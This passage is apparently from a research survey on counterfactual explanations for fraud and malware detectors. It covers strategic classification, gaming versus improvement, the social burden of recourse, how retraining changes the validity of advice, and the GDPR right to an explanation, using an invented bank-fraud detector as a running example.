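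None of these extraction studies describes a criminal who used an explanation to get past a detector, and no documented case appears to be public. Criminals do learn about deployed detectors, as they did at Tan and colleagues' payment firm, but that episode is not evidence about explanations. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that counterfactuals are safe, because if few operators send them, few attackers can have misused them. An operator might also miss such an attack, since its records could show that a payment passed but not how the sender chose the amount.

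## When is acting on a counterfactual gaming, and when is it improvement?

The holder of account A will follow a counterfactual only if he gains more from getting past the detector than he loses by making the change. Strategic classification is the study of how to design classifiers when the people being classified make this calculation. Its original aim was to prevent gaming, in which people change their features to get a better verdict while the true label stays the same. Later work also covers improvement, in which the change makes the true label better too.

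### A game between the designer and the subjects

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work adopts. It opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy many books and leave them unread.

In the game, the designer first publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if item x passes and −1 if it does not. Each subject then changes x to whichever x′ maximises

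f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change. Passing raises the first term by 2, so a subject who would fail moves to the cheapest x′ that passes if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. That cheapest x′ is a counterfactual with cost as the distance. A bank that sends counterfactuals has therefore done most of the subject's calculation for him.

The designer expects these moves and chooses f so that the verdict on the changed item matches the true label of the *original* item as often as possible. In this model, every change therefore counts as gaming. If the holder of account A gave up enough of the fraud to become innocent and the detector cleared him, the designer would count that as an error.

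Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each item has a value, and a move costs the increase in value, or nothing if the new item's value is lower. For general costs, they proved that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so an efficient method probably does not exist. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they make moving between any two items free in at least one direction. Suppose giving up one unit of fraud costs as much as removing three new devices. With separable costs, the holder of account A could then give up a unit of fraud for nothing by adding three devices.

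Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them labelled as spam. They set the cost of a change by how much revenue a spammer would lose, since a spam message without its link earns nothing. Their classifier beat a standard linear one even when there was little gaming and even when they gave it the wrong costs. But they used a formula to simulate the spammers' responses, so the test does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

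### A detector that expects the move

The invented detector flags an account when 3a + 4b is above 15. Suppose that passing is worth 2.5 to every account holder and that each unit of b costs 1 to remove. Nobody can change a in the short run, but b can still take fractional values. The holder of account A, at (3, 4), can pass by cutting b by 2.5, which costs him 2.5, the same as passing is worth. Hardt and colleagues assume that a subject stays put when the cost equals the benefit, while later work lets him move. This example follows the later work, so he moves to (3, 1.5), passes and continues the fraud.

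An operator who foresees this can make the rule stricter. Anyone is willing to remove up to 2.5 devices, and each device adds 4 points, so people can lower their totals by up to 10 points. The operator therefore lowers the limit from 15 to 5. Account C, at (1, 2), belongs to an innocent customer whom the original detector never flagged.

| Account | True label | Cost of passing with a limit of 15 | Cost of passing with a limit of 5 |
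|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 4) | fraudulent | 2.5: he moves and passes | cannot pass by removing devices |
| B (1, 5) | innocent | 2: she moves and passes | 4.5: she stays flagged |
| C (1, 2) | innocent | 0: she passes already | 1.5: she moves and passes |

The stricter rule stops the fraudster, because account A scores 9 even with no new devices. No fraudulent account can pass by removing devices, because an a of 2 or more contributes at least 6 points. The rule also catches the fraudulent account at (4, 0), which the original detector missed.

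This harms innocent customers. The holder of account C has to give up one and a half devices to keep an account that was never under suspicion. The holder of account B could have cleared herself for 2, but now needs 4.5, which is more than passing is worth to her. An innocent account at (1.8, 0) has a total of 5.4, so the detector now flags it, although its holder has no new devices to remove.

### What the stricter rule costs innocent people

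Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, called this cost the *social burden*. It is the minimum cost of getting a favourable verdict, averaged over everyone who deserves one. If B and C represent all the innocent customers, the stricter rule raises it from (2 + 0)/2 = 1 to (4.5 + 1.5)/2 = 3.

The measure includes effort that people would need to make but never do. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), count only the effort that deserving people actually make. In the example, that average falls from 1 to 0.75 because the holder of account B gives up and makes no effort. Their measure therefore makes the rule that leaves her permanently flagged look less burdensome for innocent people. An operator who tracked only the effort customers made would make the same mistake.

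Milli and colleagues considered the rule that would be most accurate if nobody responded to it. They proved that any rule that is more accurate than this one after people respond also imposes a higher social burden. They suggest that institutions choose a threshold somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy after people respond. Their proof assumes that a change takes effort only if it makes the person more likely to deserve the favourable verdict, and that larger gains take more effort.

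Proxy features violate this assumption. Removing a device burdens the holder of account B without making her any more innocent. If the operator in the invented example knew that only *a* matters, it could flag accounts where *a* is 2 or more, making no mistakes and burdening no one. Innocent customers suffer in this example because the operator kept the proxy and moved the threshold. The theorem therefore does not prove that they must suffer whenever a bank makes its detector harder to game.

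The burden also depends on how easily people can make the change. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied a single rule applied to two groups, one of which could change its features more easily. They found that the designer's best rule passes some undeserving members of that group and rejects some deserving members of the other. Their example is university admission, where richer applicants can pay for test preparation.

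In fraud detection, the low-cost group may be the fraudsters. A thief can throw away a phone bought for one job, while a family uses its phones every day. If each device costs an honest customer 2 instead of 1, the holder of account C would have to spend 3 to pass under the stricter rule. She would rather stay flagged, and the bank loses a customer whom its original detector cleared.

Hu and colleagues found cases where subsidising the change for people with high costs makes both groups worse off, because the designer responds with a stricter rule. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that subsidies reduce both the total cost of recourse and the gap between groups, but its theorems hold fixed what the institution has revealed about its rule. A bank that helped customers replace old devices would benefit them only if it did not then tighten its detector.

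*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that a classifier can be equally likely to recognise the deserving members of two groups and still impose very different burdens on them. For instance, a fraud detector might flag innocent customers from two groups equally often, but customers in one group might find it much harder to get the flag removed.

Milli and colleagues illustrated such gaps with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers made an assumption about how hard it is to raise a score by one point.

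Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, are more optimistic. They point out that the interests of an institution and its subjects are not entirely opposed, and they trained classifiers to serve both. They report large gains for users with a small loss of accuracy, though they also noted that algorithms for strategic classification were not widely used at the time. In fraud detection, a bank shares an interest in correct verdicts with its innocent customers, but not with a thief.

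### Changes that work through causes

The game of Hardt and colleagues cannot separate a fraudster who hides from one who stops. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, supplied the missing distinction. They treat a person's change as an intervention and ask what the true label would have been if she had set her features to the new values. In their notation, the improvement that a rule f produces in someone with features x is

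I(f; x) = E[Y after her response to f] − E[Y | x],

where Y is the true label, here 1 for innocent and 0 for fraudulent, and E is the expected value. A positive result is improvement, and anything else counts as gaming. Only a change to a cause of the true label can make the result positive.

| Change | Y before | Y after | I | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to (3, 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | gaming, and evasion |
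| A to (1.8, 2.4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | improvement |
| B to (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | gaming, but not evasion |

The last row shows that gaming is not always wrong. The holder of account B changes her features only to satisfy the detector, so she is gaming it, but she ends up with the verdict she deserved from the start. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" usually expresses a moral judgement from the institution's point of view. They cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how an algorithm treats them, whether or not their actions count as gaming.

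Research on recourse has often overlooked the distinction between gaming and improvement. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise most existing methods for checking only whether the advice changes the prediction. Such a method might tell a borrower to open dummy credit card accounts, which could raise her score without making her any more likely to repay. When many people follow such advice, the model also becomes less accurate.

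### Why past cases do not reveal the causes

A detector learns from past cases which features correlate with fraud, but not which of them cause it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. Contributing may make people better programmers, or good programmers may contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but applicants who started contributing because of the rule would become more skilled only in the first.

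They proved that nobody can get around this problem with a cleverer algorithm. Imagine a program that takes any set of records and a list of what each change costs. It returns a rule that makes people improve, or reports that no such rule exists. A bank that wanted to know whether feature X causes Y, or Y causes X, could then proceed as follows:

1. It names Y as the label to be improved.
2. It sets the costs so that people can afford to change only X.
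3. It asks the program for a rule.

Suppose a program could use records alone to find a rule that induces people to change X in a way that improves Y, and report failure if no such rule exists. If X causes Y, such a rule exists and the program will find it. If Y causes X, the program will report failure, because changing X cannot affect Y. Running the program on each pair of directly linked variables would therefore reveal the direction of every causal link. Records alone generally cannot reveal these directions, so no such program can work.

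The proof assumes that the bank already knows which variables are linked, and that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Miller and colleagues stress that they found no computational barrier to causal modelling, and that experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge. For example, a payment company could require a random selection of merchants to deliver sooner and see whether its losses on them fell. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes that a designer has to make some assumptions about the causal structure.

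To avoid gaming, an operator needs to consider how hard features are to change, as well as whether the rule uses proxies. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the label Y, Y causes Z, and the rule looks only at Z. People can change X and Z directly. If changing both together is easy enough compared with changing Z alone, people will change both, and Y will improve even though the rule ignores X.

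For instance, suppose that moving X by u and Z by v costs ½u² − uv + v², and that each unit of Z brings a benefit of 1. Someone who changes only Z does best at v = 0.5, for a net gain of 0.25. Someone who changes both does best at u = v = 1, for a net gain of 0.5, and this also raises Y by 1. A payment company that judged merchants only by customer complaints might see the same effect. Complaints result from bad service rather than causing it, but for many merchants the easiest way to reduce them is to send the goods.

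### Designing for improvement

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), started from the effort that produces people's features. The designer wants people to put effort into certain activities and looks for a rule that makes this their best choice. Miller and colleagues note that this approach assumes the designer already knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement, which is itself causal knowledge.

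In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people always work to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) assumes that they make enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and that they may be unsure about both the rule and the causes. The goal of passing is closer to fraud detection, where an account holder gains nothing from a score far below the threshold. It also means that someone who reforms may do so only as much as the detector requires.

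Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, build the distinction into the training of the classifier. They divide features into *immutable* ones, which nobody can change, *improvable* ones, which affect the true label, and *manipulable* ones, which people can change without affecting it. If the designer does not know what a feature does, they treat it as manipulable. Training then minimises

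(errors after people change only manipulable features) + λ · (people who still fail after changing only improvable features).

The first term makes the rule harder to game, and the second makes it easier to pass by improving. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and a very large λ produces a rule that passes everyone. In the paper's benchmarks, the method was about as accurate as existing ones and led to more improvement and less manipulation.

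The invented detector does badly on the second term, because the holder of account A could not pass even if he gave up the fraud. The retrained version considered earlier, with the score 5a + b − 11, does better, because he can pass by changing only his conduct.

Chen and colleagues also show why a designer cannot rely on people to choose the honest route. If a rule gives any weight to a manipulable feature, people who adapt will generally change that feature, at least in part. Their measure of effort includes straight-line distance as a special case, and passing is worth 2 in their model. With these values, the holder of account A passes with the least effort, exactly 2, by moving to (1.8, 2.4), which means giving up some devices and some fraud. Removing devices alone would take an effort of 2.5, more than passing is worth. He ends up innocent only because this particular measure makes changing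 both features easier than changing one.

### Who has something to improve?

In most of these models, the value of passing doesn't depend on what a person changed in order to pass. That is reasonable for a borrower, who wants the loan whether or not she qualified honestly, but it is wrong for a malware author. If he removed the part of his program that does the damage, he would have no reason to distribute it. For him, improvement means no longer writing malware, and a detector's counterfactual gives him no new reason to stop.

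The same is true of the holder of account A if he opened the account only to commit fraud. Passing is worth 2.5 to him at (3, 1.5) and nothing at (1.8, 2.4), so he will ignore honest advice even if following it costs less. Hardt and colleagues dealt with this in their spam experiment by counting lost revenue as part of the cost. A bank that wants to predict whether flagged people will reform has to do something similar, because the distance between two lists of features leaves out the income a fraudster would give up.

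Makers of borderline software, by contrast, can change their conduct and still have a product to sell. The company behind a toolbar that installs itself with another program could ask users plainly for consent and make the toolbar easy to remove, though it might earn less. If a security company flags the toolbar for how it gets installed, a counterfactual about installation points to a real improvement, while one about an incidental property of the file would only help the maker get the same toolbar past the detector.

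Merchants with risky practices can improve too. Suppose a payment company flags a shop that takes customers' money months before it delivers. If the shop fails before delivering, the customers will want their money back, so the delay itself causes losses. Delivering sooner would make the shop a better risk. But if the payment company only records the delivery time the shop advertises, the shop can change the advertisement and keep delivering as slowly as before. A feature can describe a cause of the true label and still be easy to game if nobody checks it against what the merchant does.

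A wrongly flagged user has nothing to improve. The holder of account B is innocent, so any change she makes to satisfy the detector is gaming by the causal definition and adds to the social burden. A detector trained by Chen and colleagues' method might put less weight on her devices and clear her. Her devices alone are enough to get her flagged, so advice to improve her conduct cannot help, and she needs the bank to correct its verdict.

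### How people have responded to known rules

In the models, people who learn a rule act on it, and a few reported cases suggest that real people do too. Milli and colleagues cite creditworthy American borrowers who open a certain number of credit lines within a set period to raise their scores. Like the holder of account B, these borrowers game a rule to get a verdict they deserve. Milli and colleagues also mention self-published romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Such knowledge takes time to spread, so an operator might see little gaming just after disclosing a rule and much more later.

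Someone other than the person being classified can game a rule. Suppose a government uses a poverty score to decide who receives welfare, and local officials learn the formula and enter false answers so that more households qualify. This would be gaming, because the false answers change the households' scores but not how poor they are. A similar problem may arise with a fraud detector if someone learns its rule and sells it, or uses it on behalf of many accounts.

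It is also hard to predict whether a response will be an improvement. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding staff for punctuality does not make them more productive, though an employer might expect it to.

The borrowers and the authors were not responding to counterfactuals from a fraud or malware detector. Milli and colleagues mention both only as examples and don't measure how many people gamed each rule or how much they gained.

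To predict how people would respond to its rule, a bank would need to know how much money or effort each change would take. Thieves are unlikely to tell the bank what their disguises require, so it would have to rely on estimates like those of the security experts in Tan and colleagues' study. But it could at least ask honest customers what changing would require of them.

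## What happens to a detector's accuracy once people act on its advice?

A bank that sends counterfactual explanations to flagged customers changes the accounts its detector will classify next. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) found in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that a classifier often makes more mistakes once people follow such advice, even when everyone who follows it genuinely improves.

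### Compliant and defiant responses

Fokkema and colleagues compare two error rates for the same classifier. The first is its error rate on people as they arrive. For the second, people with an unfavourable verdict receive the cheapest counterfactual, some of them carry it out, and the classifier judges everyone again. The second rate depends on how true labels respond to the change, and the paper treats two extreme cases:

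- In the **compliant** case, someone who moves from features x₀ to x becomes as likely to be good as the people who had features x all along.
- In the **defiant** case, she stays exactly as likely to be good as she was at x₀.

Gaming falls under the defiant case, where following the advice doesn't change a person's true label. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" because people in this case may have followed the advice in good faith.

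For someone who is 90% likely to be bad, the counterfactual that requires the least change leads to the decision boundary, where the classifier accepts her. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, good and bad people are equally common there.

| | Chance that she is bad | Verdict | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 90% | rejected | 10% |
| After it, compliant case | 50% | accepted | 50% |
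| After it, defiant case | 90% | accepted | 90% |

The paper's first theorem extends this to whole populations, showing that advice raises the error rate in both cases. The proof assumes that the classifier is the most accurate one possible, that both kinds of error count equally, and that good and bad are equally likely everywhere on the boundary. It also assumes that a longer move in the same direction takes more effort, so the counterfactual requiring the least effort always lies on the boundary, and that people who act on the advice make exactly the change it recommends.

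A second theorem allows for imperfect classifiers. In the defiant case, the error rate rises if and only if more than half of the people who act are bad. In the compliant case, a somewhat larger majority guarantees that the error rate does not fall. How much larger depends on how far the classifier's boundary is from the ideal one.

An operator could avoid the compliant result by recommending a point well past the boundary. If 95% of the people there are good, accepting someone who moves there is wrong only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the original rejection. Some methods for generating realistic counterfactuals recommend points past the boundary. But Fokkema and colleagues note that these methods do not check how likely the person is to be good there, so they would avoid the problem only by luck.

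### Experiments on income and credit data

None of the paper's experiments used security data, and all assumed the compliant case. For one artificial population of two overlapping groups, the formulas give an error rate of about 12% before advice and 31% after it. In the defiant case it would be 50%, because everyone passes and half of them are bad. The researchers then tried ten classifiers on three artificial datasets. On two datasets, the error rate rose for all ten classifiers. On the third, made of concentric circles, it fell from 52% to 36% for logistic regression, whose straight boundary fits circles very badly.

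The real data covered incomes and credit. Because the true labels of altered records are unknown, Fokkema and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate them. On the income data, with Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 27% and 38%, but the error rate of an ensemble of decision trees fell from 15% to 5%.

The dataset most similar to fraud data was a credit dataset in which only 7% of people were bad credit risks. Several classifiers did worse on it than a rule that accepts everyone. Advice seemed to lower the classifiers' error rates, but the estimates varied too much to confirm this.

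### Is accuracy the right measure?

Supporters of recourse can reply that the error rate is the wrong measure if people really improve. If 100 loan applicants are each 90% likely to default, rejecting them all makes 10 errors, because 10 would have repaid. If all 100 follow the advice, lower their risk of default to 50% and get loans, the classifier makes 50 errors, because 50 default. That is 40 more errors than before, even though 40 more people are able to repay a loan.

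The lender may not have lost anything either. A lender that cares only about profit sets the boundary where it breaks even, and a boundary at 50% means that a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. The profit on the 50 good loans then covers the loss on the 50 bad ones. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that maximising accuracy already implies a view about social preferences. Fokkema and colleagues answer in part that a default also harms the borrower. They accept that their conclusions might change if the operator and its users value outcomes differently.

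This reply does not apply to attackers, because evasion by definition leaves the item malicious. If a detector flags 100 programs, 90 of them malicious, and all 100 are changed just enough to pass, the 90 malicious programs now get through and are still harmful.

However, defiant responses can reduce errors. When flagged people change only their features, each guilty person who acts adds an error and each innocent person who acts removes one. In the earlier calculation, a bank flagged 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 4,995 innocent ones. If all of them followed the advice in their letters without changing their true labels, errors would fall from 4,995 to 1,000. This follows from the second theorem, because most of the people who act are innocent.

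Few banks would welcome that result, since every fraudster gets through. A bank that accepts five false alarms for each fraud it catches presumably considers a missed fraud much worse than a false alarm. If a missed fraud is more than about five times as bad, the advice does more harm than good. The result also depends on who acts. If half the fraudsters follow their letters but only a tenth of the innocent customers do, the detector misses about 500 more frauds and raises about 500 fewer false alarms, so accuracy doesn't improve even if both kinds of error count equally.

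An operator can also anticipate these responses and shift its boundary. Fokkema and colleagues show that if the shift offsets the responses exactly, defiant advice leaves the lowest achievable error rate unchanged. The same people pass as before, but some must now make a pointless change first. With compliant advice, the shift can reduce errors because the people who pass had to become better risks.

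### Advice that targets the true label

A different remedy is to change the advice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) proposed recommending only actions that are likely to change the true label. Its example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An ordinary counterfactual might recommend cough drops, which would let an infected visitor pass the screening. Improvement-focused recourse would recommend vaccination instead.

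Formally, it chooses the action a that solves

minimise cost(a), subject to P(the true label is good after a | x) ≥ γ,

where x stands for the person's present features and γ is the required confidence. The detector's verdict does not appear in the condition. König and colleagues instead use the same causal knowledge to build a predictor that recognises improvement. If that predictor accepts people whose probability of being good is above t, it accepts someone who follows the advice with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the guarantee is 90%.

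They argue that an institution should not guarantee acceptance for changes that improve nothing, because such a promise is "a binding commitment to misclassification". In simulations where gaming was possible and took little effort, ordinary counterfactuals led to almost no improvement. In one simulation, an employer assessed programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where they publish code. The advice from counterfactuals was to publish more often, while the advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or gain experience. The improvement-focused advice took more effort to follow, but it nearly always still worked when the researchers fitted another model to the same data.

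The method requires knowledge of what causes the true label. Its individual version requires a complete causal model, and its version for groups of similar people requires a causal diagram and no hidden common causes. The method also offers no recommendations for innocent people such as the holder of account B. König and colleagues treat contesting a decision as a separate goal from recourse, and suggest additional explanations for people who want to contest one.

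### When the operator retrains the model

So far the classifier has stayed fixed, but operators regularly retrain their models on new data, including data about people who followed earlier advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, asked when a retrained model will still accept those people. They call advice *performatively valid* if the best possible updated model accepts everyone the original model would have accepted, no matter what share of the new data comes from people who followed advice.

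If there are no hidden common causes, advice can provably fail this test in only two ways. Both involve *effect variables*, features that the true label influences, as programming skill influences GitHub activity. The first is that the advice tells people to change an effect variable. The second is that the verdict or the choice of advice depends on one.

The invented detector illustrates the first way. If fraudsters and innocent customers all remove new devices, the number of devices is no longer a good sign of fraud, and a retrained detector gives it less weight. The version considered earlier, with the score 5a + b − 11, gives 5.5 to the fraudster who moved to (3, 1.5), so it flags him again. It gives −3 to the innocent customer who moved to (1, 3), so she still passes. A lender breaks a promise when its advice stops working, but here the advice stops working only for the fraudster.

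Innocent customers may do worse if the detector cannot measure the conduct itself. Suppose all 5,995 flagged customers follow their letters and end up with the same features as 10,000 other accounts, of which 10 are fraudulent. The share of fraud in this group rises from 0.1% to 6.3%. A bank that flags every group with more than 5% fraud will now flag all 15,995 accounts, including those of 9,990 innocent customers whom it had never flagged before and whose features had not changed.

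The second way can make even advice about a genuine cause fail. In an example from the paper, half the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. Everyone with a degree shows GitHub activity, but applicants without one show it only if they are qualified. The company rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity and tells them to get a degree. These applicants have little autonomy, an unrecorded trait, so only 18% of them are qualified even after they get the degree.

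Now the company retrains on 1,000 records, 800 from the original population and 200 from people who followed the advice. The original records include 400 applicants with a degree and GitHub activity, of whom 220 are qualified. The advice adds 200 more who look the same, of whom about 36 are qualified. About 256 of these 600 applicants are therefore qualified, or 43%, so a company that requires 50% will reject them all, including those who had a degree from the start.

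### Conditions under which advice stays valid

König, Fokkema and colleagues guarantee validity if neither the model nor the advice uses effect variables at all. But this can make the model much less accurate, because effects are often good predictors. They therefore give two weaker conditions. Under either one, advice that changes only causes stays valid, even if the model uses effects:

- **The unrecorded influences change.** Whatever else affected the true label and its effects is drawn afresh after the person acts. The paper's example is a psychiatric patient whose risk on a given day depends partly on the weather.
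- **The features remain equally informative.** The unrecorded influences stay the same, but a person's new features reveal as much about them as the old ones did. This holds, for instance, if the causes act linearly and the unrecorded influences simply add to the result.

In the degree example, autonomy stays the same, and GitHub activity stops revealing it once an applicant has a degree, so neither condition holds.

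The researchers tested three kinds of advice on artificial data and in a simulation based on real college grades. They retrained each model on data of which a third came from people who had followed advice. In the college simulation, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and for causal recourse, which accounts for links among the features but not for the true label, while it did not change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the results show what happens when gaming is the easy option but not how often that is the case.

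### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Avasarala and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a model that retraining leaves unchanged once people have responded to it. In their framework, the score is linear and the effort an action takes grows with the square of its size. If the model has one feature of weight w, and raising it by a takes effort a²/κ, a person does best at a = κw/2. When w is 1 and κ is 2, she raises both the feature and her score by 1. If the feature is a cause that raises the true outcome by the same amount, the score is as accurate as before. If it is a proxy, the score is now 1 too high, and retraining has to correct it.

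Retraining provably settles if κ, which measures how strongly people respond, is small enough. The limit on κ is lower when the effects of people's actions spread further through causal links. In experiments, repeated full retraining settled at every tested value of κ on Taiwanese credit data, but failed to settle at the larger values on partly artificial loan data.

According to the paper's abstract, recourse that ignores causes can provoke large, misdirected responses, while causal recourse leads to equilibria with less gaming. The experiments in the main text instead compare equilibrium models with a naive model trained as if nobody would respond. The naive model did worse as responses grew stronger. This supports taking responses into account, but it provides less evidence about how much the causal information contributes.

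*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a more general reason why advice about proxies might fade. It treats outcomes as a combination of a stable part, which does not depend on the model, and a part that the model's predictions influence. With a suitable penalty on large predictions, repeated retraining converges to a multiple of the stable part, even if the model's influence is much stronger than that part. The theory is not about recourse or security. It also covers the case where the stable part changes over time, and then there may be no single model to converge to. This is the more likely case when attackers keep inventing new frauds.

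Advice can fail even without retraining if the operator always flags a fixed share of items, as in Carminati and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a bank flags the ten highest-scoring accounts, and all ten holders lower their scores to just under the old cut-off. They still have the ten highest scores, so the bank flags them again. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies the equivalent problem for applicants competing for a limited number of loans or university places. Jabbari proposes setting higher targets that account for how everyone else responds. Personal targets allowed more people to succeed, but took more effort to meet.

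### Late labels and attackers who need no advice

Retraining can correct for defiant responses only after the operator learns the true labels. Customers may take weeks to notice and report a fraudulent payment. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of payment fraud, simulates this delay by updating its system every week but withholding the most recent cycle's outcomes, so each update uses results only up to two cycles earlier. A fraudster who finds a way past such a system can keep using that method for some time before retraining includes any labels from his fraud.

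The operator may not notice a change in the meantime. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a preprint by an independent researcher, used about 590,000 online transactions to test warning signals that do not need labels. The signals detected every artificial change that altered the features, but missed changes that left the features looking the same and altered their relation to fraud. Fraudsters who copy the features of honest customers aim for this kind of change. The experiment used fraud data but did not involve recourse.

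Malware analysts face similar delays. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels usually arrive late, which limits the usefulness of methods that monitor a detector's errors. *ADAPT* (2025) works around the delay by retraining a malware detector on its own predictions. This helps the detector keep up with gradual change, but a malicious program that has evaded the detector could enter the training data labeled as benign.

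Malware authors also adapt without advice. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. *FARM* (2026) cites a study in which a malware detector's performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months. Fokkema and colleagues treat gaming that would happen anyway as part of the original data, so their theorems measure only the additional effect of advice, which may be small for a detector that attackers already evade.

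The calculation for defiant responses applies directly to malware and fraud, since it depends only on the true labels of the people who act. The results for compliant responses apply at most to people who can improve, such as makers of borderline software and merchants with risky practices. The guarantees for causal advice are harder to transfer, because they assume that the same causes keep operating while the operator collects new data. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) presents a theoretical model that combines recourse with checks for cheating. In this model, users can all come to improve, but only from certain starting conditions, and the population then moves in cycles.

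König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue that advice should stay valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date. A lender, for example, might promise to honour its advice for six months. A bank that may have to change its fraud detector overnight can't safely promise this to every flagged customer, because a fraudster who received the same advice could demand that the bank honour it.

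## What explanation is a flagged user owed, and what do they get today?

The law may require a bank to explain a flag. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. In 2025 the EU's highest court suggested that a company can satisfy one of these rights by telling someone how different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The holder of account B might still never receive one, because many of the laws that require explanations make exceptions for suspected fraud.

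### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

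A frozen bank account probably affects someone significantly enough. The decision may not be *solely* automated, though, because in many banks an analyst looks at the detector's alarm before anyone freezes the account. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A fraud score that analysts almost always follow might count for the same reason, but that case was about credit.

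Lawyers had long disputed whether these articles contain a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 does. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm's only explanation to CK was that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

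An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should get much more:

- the personal data behind each factor in her score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the firm had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the firm's description of the formula.

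The Court of Justice required less than this. The company must explain, concisely and in plain terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. For profiling like CK's, the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

This passage permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. In its press summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A bank could try to meet the standard another way, such as by describing the main factors and how they counted against the customer. But it could not give a false explanation to mislead fraudsters, because the explanation has to match the procedure the bank used.

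### How much such an explanation gives away

The Court rejected the formula because an ordinary person would not understand it. It did not consider whether someone might use an explanation to evade the system, and CK's case did not raise the question. A counterfactual is easier to understand than a formula, but it does not always reveal less. One counterfactual can be enough to reconstruct a linear detector, as with the letter to the holder of account A.

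The GDPR can help a fraudster obtain the detector's features and the values the bank recorded for him, two of the things he needs for that reconstruction. The explanation must let him understand which of his personal data the bank used, and a separate part of Article 15 entitles him to the data themselves. The Court added that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile the firm had generated about her. If a fraudster has the same right to his fraud profile, he might obtain his score.

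The right to the data is also enough for the holder of account B if the bank has counted one phone twice. She can find the error without a counterfactual by comparing the bank's record with the phones she owns, and the GDPR then gives her a right to have the record corrected. If the bank has counted her devices correctly, she cannot tell from the data alone that they were the problem.

### When a company wants to keep its rule secret

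Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a country cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance. The weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all.

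A fraud detector's rules could qualify as a trade secret under EU law, which protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If so, a bank could ask the authority to weigh the interest of account B's holder in an explanation against the danger that fraudsters would learn the rule. This would let someone outside the bank check its reasons for not explaining, but such a proceeding is slow for a customer who cannot pay her rent.

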